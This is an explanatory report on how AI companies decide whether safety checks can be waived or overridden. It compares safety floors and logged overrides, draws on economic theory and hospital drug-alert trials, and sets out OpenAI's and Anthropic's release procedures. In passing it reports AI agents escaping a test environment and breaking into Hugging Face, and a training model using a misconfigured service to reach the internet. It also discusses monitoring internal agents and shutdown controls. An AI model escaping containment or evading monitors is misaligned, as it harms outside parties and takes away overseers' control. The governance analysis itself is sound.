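# Safety minimums that cannot be waived, and recorded overrides of safety checks, in AI organisations

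## What a safety floor and a logged override are

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them before release for dangerous abilities and for the strength of the protections around them. A *safety check* is any test, review or approval that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. A company can decide in advance what happens when a check fails. It can make the check a *floor*, a minimum safety requirement that nobody inside the organisation has authority to waive in a particular case. Or it can permit a *logged override*, which lets a named person go ahead despite the failed check if they record their name, the reason and the time, and others can review the decision later.

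An invented case shows why the choice between a floor and an override matters. A company plans to release a model on Thursday. The model could help an amateur produce a known pathogen, so the company's rules require a filter that blocks requests for such help and stops at least 99 of 100 prepared attacks. On Tuesday the filter stops 94. The engineers want three weeks to fix it. Two large customers have timed their own products to the launch, and a competitor will probably release a similar model within the month.

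### One failed test under three rules

Suppose the check is only advisory. The test team sends its result to the product lead, who decides that 94 is close enough and releases the model without breaking any rule. If harm follows later, an investigator may find the test result in somebody's inbox but may never learn whether anyone considered it, or who did.

Now suppose the company allows overrides. An *override* is a decision by an authorised person to proceed although a check has failed. In this company, only the chief executive is authorised. He looks at the six attacks that got through, concludes that five of them drew out nothing beyond what a standard textbook contains, and writes this down with his name and the date. The override is *logged* because his approval has no force until he has made this record. The rules may also require him to add a *compensating control*, a temporary substitute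 protection, such as limiting access to customers whose identity the company has verified until the filter passes. The model is still released on Thursday, and a board committee will read his reasons next month.

Under a floor, nobody at the company, including the chief executive, has the authority to approve the release. The company can repair the filter and test again, remove the biology from the model, or move the date. It misses the Thursday release date even if the chief executive was right about the six attacks, so a company has to choose with some care which checks to make floors.

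### Exceptions and changed rules

A *waiver* is an override that a company grants in advance for a stated case or period. For example, a company might exempt a small research preview from the filter test until 1 March. The requirement stays in the rulebook and applies again when the waiver runs out.

An *amendment* changes the written rule itself. If the company edits its policy on Wednesday so that the filter need stop only 90 attacks in 100, the model passes without an override. An exception leaves a visible difference between the rule and what the company did, whereas an amendment removes that difference by changing the rule for this model and every later one. A floor is therefore only as firm as the procedure for amending it, because a ban on waivers does not by itself restrain the people who can edit the policy.

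Companies have such procedures. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, several senior officers and an internal safety group may propose changes, the legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to a committee of the board. OpenAI commits to publishing each material change, with its justification, within 30 days. If the invented company had the same rule, the public might not learn of Wednesday's edit until almost a month after Thursday's release.

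Anthropic's safety policy provides examples of both kinds of departure. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an "escape clause" in a footnote to earlier versions. From the second version, this clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent ones. Using the clause would have been an exception that the policy allowed for. In February 2026 Anthropic instead amended the policy, removing its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, think the open amendment was preferable. They argue that a company that relies on an escape clause has an incentive to claim that it is adding little risk even when it is adding a lot.

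Amendments can be harder to spot when they change a definition or a test. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, points out that a model that crossed a company's internal risk threshold early in the year may later count as below it because the company has changed how it measures the risk. Outsiders cannot tell this change from a real improvement in safety, even when the company acted in good faith.

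### How a frontier company decides on a release

These rules are usually part of a *safety framework*, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Californian law now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

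The process starts with capability tests. OpenAI first runs automated tests that serve as a rough proxy for danger. If the results don't rule out a dangerous capability, the company can turn to slower methods, such as having experts try to get harmful help from the model or using evaluations by outside organisations. It then compares the evidence with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out.

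Thresholds can also be numerical. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, sets a hacking threshold that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must also verify the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

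The next question is whether the safeguards work, which is where the invented company's filter failed. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Typically, safety staff gather the evidence, a committee of senior safety people makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a small group of leaders decides, and the board oversees the decision or can step in. Companies divide these powers differently. OpenAI's board has a committee that can halt a release, and its chair testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to the advocacy project Not For Private Gain (2026).

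Checks can apply at stages other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates protections during research from those for internal use and for public release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Of the twelve frameworks METR examined, nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

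Such conditions can look like floors on paper and still leave considerable discretion. OpenAI undertakes not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. But it also describes the finding on whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. People who want to release a model can often reach the judgement they need without overriding anything. A ban on waivers is therefore more effective when a second person could measure the requirement and get the same result, as with a test of whether a filter stops 99 attacks.

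### Why people break rules they believe in

The chief executive in the example may have written the 99-in-100 rule himself, and meant it. But by Wednesday he is under pressure to set it aside. Customers have planned around the launch date, and revenue the company has already forecast depends on it. The company has also spent heavily on training the model. Neither a release nor a delay will recover that money, but people find sunk costs hard to ignore.

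Rivals are a harder case because the argument about them may be correct. Anthropic defended its 2026 amendment by arguing that a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they also think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

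Safeguards also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If passing a threshold brings such costs, a company has a motive to find that its model has not passed it. Anthropic gave this as another reason for its amendment, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold under the old policy would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

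Outsiders can rarely see how much such pressures influenced a particular decision. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. The claim about culture is still an allegation, and it concerns how OpenAI contained models during testing rather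 than an executive overruling a failed release check.

All of this can happen in good faith. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one failed filter test in twenty points to a real danger, that releasing a real danger does $1 billion of harm, and that a three-week delay costs $20 million. The expected harm of releasing after a failed test is then $50 million, so the company is right to adopt a rule of waiting. On Wednesday the chief executive studies the six attacks and decides that the chance of real danger is closer to one in a hundred. That lowers the expected harm to $10 million, and releasing looks like the better choice. It would look better at any estimate below one in fifty.

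He still believes in the rule but thinks he has met a case it was not meant for. He may be right, but he made the estimate when $20 million depended on it. If the same motive leads him to estimate "one in a hundred" after each of twenty failed tests, each decision will look sensible to him, but together they will save the company $400 million in delays and, on average, do $1 billion of harm.

His estimate need not even change. When the company wrote the rule, the delay would have affected some future launch that nobody had yet planned. By Wednesday the launch has a date and two angry customers, while the harm is as vague and distant as ever. Economists call it time inconsistency when a plan that seemed best in advance no longer seems best once it is time to carry it out, although nothing relevant has changed.

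### What each device is for

A floor removes the chief executive's choice. He can still form his estimate of one in a hundred, but he can't act on it, and his colleagues have little to gain by lobbying him. This is useful when the company trusts its judgement in January more than its judgement two days before a launch. The drawback is that the floor also blocks him when he has noticed something the company did not foresee in writing the rule.

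A logged override leaves the choice with the chief executive and records his name beside it. He can use what he knows about the six attacks, but he has to write down his reasoning before he learns how things turn out. One entry proves little, but after twenty a reviewer can check how often his "one in a hundred" cases went wrong and whether they tended to fall in the week of a launch. The record won't stop him from overriding the check on Thursday, and it is useful only if someone in a position to object reads it.

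A company can use both a safety floor and a logged override on the same test. For example, it might bar everyone from releasing a model whose filter stops fewer than 90 attacks, but let the chief executive sign a logged override for one whose filter stops 90 to 98.

### The term "governance floor"

"Governance floor" is not a settled term in the literature, and several existing practices overlap with it. The closest are "red lines", which *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* defines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses". Its examples include mass surveillance of public spaces and AI systems passing themselves off as human. Like floors, red lines allow no exceptions, but they govern what people do with AI and how AI systems behave, whereas a floor, in this report's sense, governs whether a company may go ahead after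 a failed check.

People also use "floor" to mean a minimum standard across an industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI as a minimum standard of practice. A company could meet such a standard and still let its chief executive waive internal checks that go beyond it.

The halting conditions in company frameworks come closest to a safety floor, provided that the company gives nobody the power to waive them. So do the commitments that Anthropic now makes regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping at least its current level of protection on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. However, Williams and Freund observe that, since the 2026 amendment, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet those commitments.

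## Deciding which checks nobody may waive

A company loses something whenever a floor blocks a release that would have been safe, so it needs a reason to prefer a floor to the case-by-case judgement of a well-informed executive. Economists have argued since at least the 1940s about the closely related question of whether governments should follow fixed rules or decide each case as it comes.

### The case for tying one's own hands

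Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule, even if it wants what its citizens want and knows what its actions will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's sensible course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. Builders can predict this, so they build, and army engineers later put up the dams. A law against building on the plain would have given a better result.

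Deciding case by case gives the best result only if people's earlier choices don't matter or don't depend on what they expect the decider to do later. In the invented company with the failing filter, two customers timed their products to Thursday's launch, presumably because they expected it to happen whatever the filter test showed. If everyone had known that nobody could release a model with a failing filter, the customers might have waited for the result before fixing a date, and the engineers might have started on the filter a month earlier. A minimum that people believe cannot be waived can therefore prevent some of the pressure to waive it.

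A safety minimum can't prevent all of the harm. A competitor with a similar model will probably release it whether or not the company has a minimum, and may even hurry if it knows the company cannot respond.

Kydland and Prescott stress that their argument does not require officials to be stupid or evil. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, adds that officials are sometimes short-sighted or misguided. She models a country whose government is farsighted in some periods and myopic in others. If a myopic government is likely enough, a simple rule is worthwhile because it restrains that government a lot and a farsighted one only a little. An AI company has a similar reason to bind itself if it cannot be sure who will be chief executive in three years, or how patient that person will be in the week of a launch.

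Stokey also describes an alternative to binding rules. Someone who deals with the same people repeatedly may keep promises voluntarily, because they would stop trusting him if he broke one. But this depends on how well those people can see what he did, and outsiders see very little of how AI companies reach their release decisions.

### The case for an escape clause

Rules work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. *Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1988) studies this problem in central banks. A central bank can temporarily raise employment by causing inflation that workers don't expect. If they do expect it, they ask for higher wages, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A fixed rule for the growth of the money supply removes the temptation to cause surprise inflation, but it also stops the bank from responding to a war, a jump in commodity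 prices or a market panic. Such events are too rare for anyone to write good instructions for them in advance.

Flood and Isard propose that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and override it in abnormal ones, incurring a penalty when it does. The penalty might be lower bonuses or long sessions of questioning by Congress. It should be severe enough that the bank overrides the rule only when a large shock hits.

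Whether this mixture beats a strict rule depends on the size of the temptation relative to the possible shocks. In their model, the temptation comes from the gap between the output society wants and the output that wage bargains aim for. In a worked example, shocks of every size up to some maximum are equally likely, and society cares equally about stable prices and stable output. The mixture then does best whenever the gap is smaller than the largest possible shock. If the gap is three-eighths of that shock, the bank follows the rule half the time under their formula. As the gap grows towards the size of the largest shock, the share of justified overrides falls to zero and the strict rule becomes the best choice.

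The same comparison is useful for safety checks. A minimum that nobody can waive suits a check that people will be strongly tempted to set aside and that rarely meets a situation its designers didn't foresee. If large surprises are likely, a recorded override is better, provided that using it has some unwelcome consequence for the person who decides to. Flood and Isard warn that their argument does not support announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously.

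### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what a company gives up by allowing overrides or by forbidding them.

Suppose a model has failed a check. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm of releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from blocking a safe one. If the check allows overrides, let *a* be the chance that the decider overrides it when the model is dangerous, and *b* the chance of an override when the model is safe.

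Under a floor the company never releases the model, so it loses *C* whenever the danger was not real. Its average cost is (1−*q*)·*C*. With an overridable check, the company suffers *q*·*a*·*H* on average from dangers that the decider lets through, and (1−*q*)·(1−*b*)·*C* from safe models that he blocks. The floor is cheaper when

*q*·*a*·*H* > (1−*q*)·*b*·*C*.

The left side is the harm the floor prevents, and the right side is the loss from blocking safe models that the decider would have released.

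Suppose that one failed check in five points to a real danger (*q* = 0.2), and that a fairly good decider overrides 30% of real alarms (*a* = 0.3) and 80% of false ones (*b* = 0.8). The floor then has the lower expected loss if *H* is more than about 10.7 times *C*. If a deadline leads the decider to override 60% of real alarms, that threshold falls to about 5.3 times *C*.

The required ratio of *H* to *C* is the odds that the alarm is false, (1−*q*)/*q*, multiplied by *b*/*a*, which measures the decider's judgement. If he overrides real and false alarms equally often, *b*/*a* equals one and his decisions are no better than a weighted coin toss. The table gives the value that *H*/*C* must exceed for a floor to have the lower expected loss, with *b* fixed at 0.8.

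| Chance that the danger is real | Calm decider (*a* = 0.3) | Decider under pressure (*a* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| 1% | 264 | 132 |

In the filter example, one failed test in twenty pointed to a real danger, the harm was $1 billion and the delay cost $20 million, so *H* is 50 times *C*. With a calm decider, the floor costs $19 million per failed test and the overridable check costs almost the same, $18.8 million. Under pressure, the overridable check costs $33.8 million. The choice here depends almost entirely on how far pressure impairs the decider's judgement.

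Nobody has published values of *a* and *b* for an AI company. A log of overrides would help a company estimate them, but only partly, because the company may never learn whether a model it never released was really dangerous.

The formula also leaves things out. It treats *C* as a business loss, although blocking a model can cause harm too, for example if that model fixes a security hole in the one customers are using. It adds *H* and *C* as if the same people bore both, although the company bears the loss from delay and strangers may suffer most of the harm. It applies only after a model has failed the check, so it doesn't account for people who game the check to make the model pass.

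If staff game the test, an overridable check can become a better choice than a floor. Suppose that a floor, but not an overridable check, leads staff to hide one in ten real dangers from the test. With a calm decider and *q* at 0.2, *H* must then be more than 16 times *C* for the floor to be better, up from 10.7 times when nothing is hidden. If staff hide three in ten, the floor lets through as many dangers as the decider would have, and it is never better.

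### A drug alert that was hard to override

Hospitals have run a randomised trial of something close to a safety minimum that cannot be waived. When doctors order drugs by computer, the software can show a warning they may dismiss (a soft stop) or block the order (a hard stop). Doctors tend to ignore most of the warnings they can dismiss. In August 2006, Strom and Schinnar's team began testing a "nearly hard stop" at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals (*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011). It applied to orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

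The team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The control group kept the hospital's existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician to point out the risk, so the trial compared the block with a human warning rather than with no protection.

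The researchers counted a case as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, and in 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have set off the alert. The block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the groups still differed at the end. The cases came from only 55 clinicians in one group and 45 in the other, so a few people's habits could have shifted the percentages.

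After about six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial. Four patients in the group with the block had missed treatment they needed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The patients' records showed no clot or infection that the delays could have caused. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

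The trial shows that a hard stop can change what people do, but not how often the change was right, because the researchers did not establish which blocked orders were dangerous and which were justified. They measured how often clinicians backed down, but not the formula's *a* and *b* separately. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

Some of those orders were probably justified. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported in a press release that about 300 patients a year were still receiving both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with HIV patients. The hospitals had kept the pharmacist's phone call and not the block.

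Delaying a model release will seldom hurt anyone as directly as delaying a drug. The trial is better evidence that designers overlook legitimate exceptions than evidence of how often AI companies would encounter them.

### Later research on hard stops

*Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a hard stop that caused no such trouble. It blocked unnecessary tests for *C. difficile*, a gut infection. The infection causes only 10–20% of diarrhoea among hospital patients like those in the study, and the test also picks up people who carry the bacterium without being ill from it. The block reduced unnecessary testing and recorded infections, and the hospital had no reports of harm from delayed tests. The researchers think hard stops work better than soft ones and that hospitals underuse them. This hard stop probably went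 better partly because waiting for a test usually does less harm than waiting for a drug.

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research on hard stops more widely. Its definition includes blocks that nobody can lift and blocks that only a third party can lift, so it covers both floors and some overridable checks. According to the trade publication TechTarget, the review concluded that hard stops need careful testing with users and a thorough search for possible harms. One study in the review attributed clinicians' acceptance of a hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

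The wider evidence on prescribing alerts is less solid than one might expect from the number of studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) found that most studies reported better prescribing, but most fell short on quality. Only two of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight eligible studies, from 1990 to the end of 2024, that compared care with these alerts to similar care without them.

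Hospital staff also disagree about what counts as success. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted better treatment and results for patients. An AI company that judged its safety minimums only by whether staff obeyed them could miss cases like those of the four patients in Pennsylvania.

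### What makes a check suitable as a floor

The formula and the hospital evidence point to five conditions. The harm should be severe or irreversible, because a large *H* justifies blocking many safe releases and a company cannot learn from a mistake it cannot repair.

Two people who check the condition should also get the same answer, as with the filter test. Kydland and Prescott likewise wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when an official departed from them. Stokey reports that a central bank that can't bind itself may do better with a target the public can observe directly, even if another target is more closely tied to inflation.

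A check that nobody may waive should rarely raise false alarms, since each one blocks a safe release. Legitimate exceptions, where the alarm is correct but going ahead is justified, should also be rare. For example, an HIV patient who needs both drugs does face a higher risk of bleeding, but giving them may still be right.

Finally, the company needs a safe fallback for when the check blocks it. Often it can keep its current model in service.

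### Four AI checks

Completing dangerous-capability tests is probably the best candidate for a minimum that nobody may waive. The company would have to finish a listed set of tests before release, whatever the results. Anyone can compare the list with the test records, and if tests are unfinished, the company can usually wait a few days or weeks. An urgent repair to a model already in use might justify an exception, which the company can handle by defining in advance which changes are too small to need the full set. The main weakness is that a hurried team can complete every test badly, so the minimum should also specify how much time and effort each test must get.

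The security of model weights meets the condition on harm most clearly. Anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. The standard in METR's template is roughly "secure enough to stop most attackers", but experts may disagree about whether a company meets it. A firmer minimum would list particular protections, such as requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, and forbid moving the weights to any system that lacks them. If a system lacked them, the company would leave the weights where they are, which is much less disruptive than halting its work.

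Monitoring internal agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on the company's own computers, can involve two separate requirements. The first is that a monitor be running whenever an agent can use outside tools. Software can verify this, and the company can pause the agents if the monitor fails. The July breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing illustrates the possible harm. The first requirement could be a floor, perhaps with a narrow exception for agents that are defending the company against an attack in progress. The second would be that every alert stop the agent's work until somebody has investigated. If most alerts are false, as seems likely with a sensitive monitor, staff should be able to override them and record why.

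A cut-off score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, is easy to verify but often a poor floor, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a company requires a filter to stop at least 99 of 100 attacks drawn at random from a large pool. A filter that stops 99% of all attacks in the pool would fail that test about 26% of the time, but a floor of 90 would almost never block it. This is a reason to set the floor well below the required score and allow logged overrides for scores in between.

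Scores can also mislead for reasons other than chance. A model that scores well on hacking problems may still be unable to break into a real company, and developers can train a model or a filter to do well on problems they know will be in the test. When a model or filter misses a cut-off, further tests are often a better response than a ban that nobody can lift.

### Vague floors and outdated ones

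A company might set a safety minimum that requires it to "sufficiently minimise risk" before release. Critics can fairly object that this binds nobody, since a chief executive who wants to launch can judge the risk low enough. This may be worse than a logged override, because the executive uses the same discretion but leaves no record of waiving anything.

Central banks gave themselves similar leeway. Flood and Isard note that most stated their money growth targets as ranges. Some switched from one measure of money to another, and some announced targets for several measures that they could not easily control independently.

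One objection to precise floors is that they go out of date. A filter may stop all 100 attacks that the company prepared in January but very few of those that people have invented by June. A precise threshold can also become too strict, blocking models whose abilities are now harmless because defences have improved. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so it needs a faster way to revise its thresholds, but it may also use that process to weaken them.

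A company can avoid part of this problem by precisely specifying the test procedure instead of the test's content. It could require an outside tester to write 100 new attacks in the month before each release, and bar the release if the filter stops fewer than 90. The attacks then stay current without any change to the rule. Somebody still has to choose a competent tester, and one who is friendly to the company could write easy attacks.

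A company can take a different approach to checks that nobody can specify so firmly. Flood and Isard argue that a central bank could define its rules more precisely if everyone understood that it might override them in unusual circumstances. Similarly, a company that keeps its wording vague because it fears being bound by a number can write the number down and allow logged overrides. A reviewer can then see each time the company releases a model that missed the number.

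## Who has the power to overrule a safety check in AI companies

A company that allows overrides of its safety checks has to say who may make them, and if it also sets minimums that cannot be waived, it needs somebody who can enforce them against the chief executive. OpenAI publishes a fairly detailed account of how it makes release decisions, so its procedure is a good one to apply to the invented company's filter, which stopped 94 attacks when the rules required 99.

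### A failed test at OpenAI

The procedure is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's capability thresholds. Staff test the model and write two reports. The first covers what the model can do, and the second lists the ways it could cause severe harm and states how well each protection works and how much risk remains. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 94 would appear in the second report.

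Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, approves the harm scenarios the company tests for, and can ask for more testing. It only makes a recommendation about the release itself. For example, it might find the filter inadequate and recommend selling the model only to customers whose identity OpenAI has verified. OpenAI wants such recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

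The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. He can also decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". A chief executive who thinks 94 is good enough can therefore proceed without persuading the group or waiting for its answer.

On paper, he does need to take a different view of the risk. OpenAI's rules bar it from deploying a model with a dangerous capability at the "High" level, the lower of its two thresholds, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard is vague enough that he could release the model by judging the risk low enough, without recording a waiver.

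The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the chief executive to tell the committee before a release that he has rejected the group's advice, so the committee may not find out in time to intervene. It evidently hears of some releases in time, since its chair has testified that it twice formally requested a delay.

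OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, it also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It publishes its reasoning for major releases, sometimes with redactions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They could then compare the recommendation with what the company did. Neither framework requires the chief executive to state that he overruled the group.

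### Reviews before internal use

Somebody may want to force through decisions other than a release. In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life and said a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it is available to customers.

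Moving a model from research to internal use can matter as much as launching it publicly. Employees can then give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only some internal use, including agents deployed only internally that substantially advanced the capability frontier.

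It is less clear who can overrule a failed review at these earlier stages. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. This could mean that every contested case reaches the group, or that the staff who want to use the model choose which cases to send.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop work. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It works through the shared computing infrastructure, so research teams do not have to build their own shutdown systems. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

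A company can reasonably let dozens of employees stop a model but only a few restart it, because a mistaken restart may do irreversible harm, while a mistaken stop wastes some computing time. IT之家 does not report who can stop or restart a model at OpenAI.

### A rule that says "halt"

The strictest wording in the 2025 framework concerns "Critical" capabilities, the higher of its two thresholds. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

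In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra, its next model, also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described the safeguards this required.

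In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by then, so the April 2025 version is still the best public guide to who decides.

OpenAI may not have broken the rule, since it did pause work and the rule required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. But the framework lets the company's leaders, who also want the model finished, judge whether the safeguards are suitable. If the people bound by a halt can end it by deciding they have done enough, the halt is more like a conditional override than a minimum that cannot be waived.

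### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to release it. Before deployment, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

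Requiring two executives to agree protects somewhat against one person's haste, but less against pressure that the whole company feels, because both executives have a product to launch and the same competitors to worry about.

Version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite, so the older text may no longer describe each officer's role accurately. The Trust has since gained some powers. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2, in force from 29 April, lets the Trust request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from its deployed models. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly.

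These are powers to inspect. A damning review might persuade the board to withdraw a model, and the Trust could in time elect different directors, but the review itself would not stop a release. Version 3.1 had earlier clarified that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it.

An earlier decision shows why it matters who makes the final determination. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

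Anthropic's remedy was to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the new model had crossed the threshold. This made the contested judgement about the threshold less important.

### The other companies, and a comparison

METR lists accountability among the common elements of company frameworks, but companies mean different things by it. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, and gave several internal councils as examples. Meta's framework of the same month had senior decision-makers review researchers' findings. Under xAI's 2025 framework, "risk owners" were each responsible for reducing particular risks.

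All three companies may have changed these arrangements since. At the time, an outsider could not have determined which individual could approve a release after a failed check, or whether anyone outside management could block it. A council may decide more carefully than one executive, but it also makes it harder to attribute the decision to a particular person.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been specific enough to compare point by point.

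| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Final decider | The chief executive or a person he designates | Until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together |
| Independent veto before release | None, though the board may reverse a decision | None under version 2.2; the Trust can now request outside review of Risk Reports |
| Duty to record | The advisory group's reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk | Risk Reports |
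| Duty to tell the board | The board's committee can see the process and demand reports | Until February 2026, share the decision with the board and the Trust before deployment; since April, brief the Trust regularly |
| Duty to publish | Tests, results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions allowed | Risk Reports and changes to the policy |

### Rules without an exception clause

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists no exceptions to its ban on releasing models with unacceptable residual risk, but that does not show that nobody can make one. An executive who ignored the ban would face consequences only if somebody else had the power to impose them.

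The explicit exception in the *Preparedness Framework* may constrain OpenAI more than an executive's discretion to judge a risk acceptable, because an executive could use that discretion to release a model without announcing any exception. The explicit exception lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

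To make the ban impossible to waive, a company would have to state in writing that no officer, including the chief executive, may approve a release after a failed check. It would also have to make the release depend on something, such as a second signature, from a person the chief executive cannot instruct. Otherwise, the chief executive could still order the launch, and staff would have to choose between following the rule and obeying their boss.

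### NASA's technical authority

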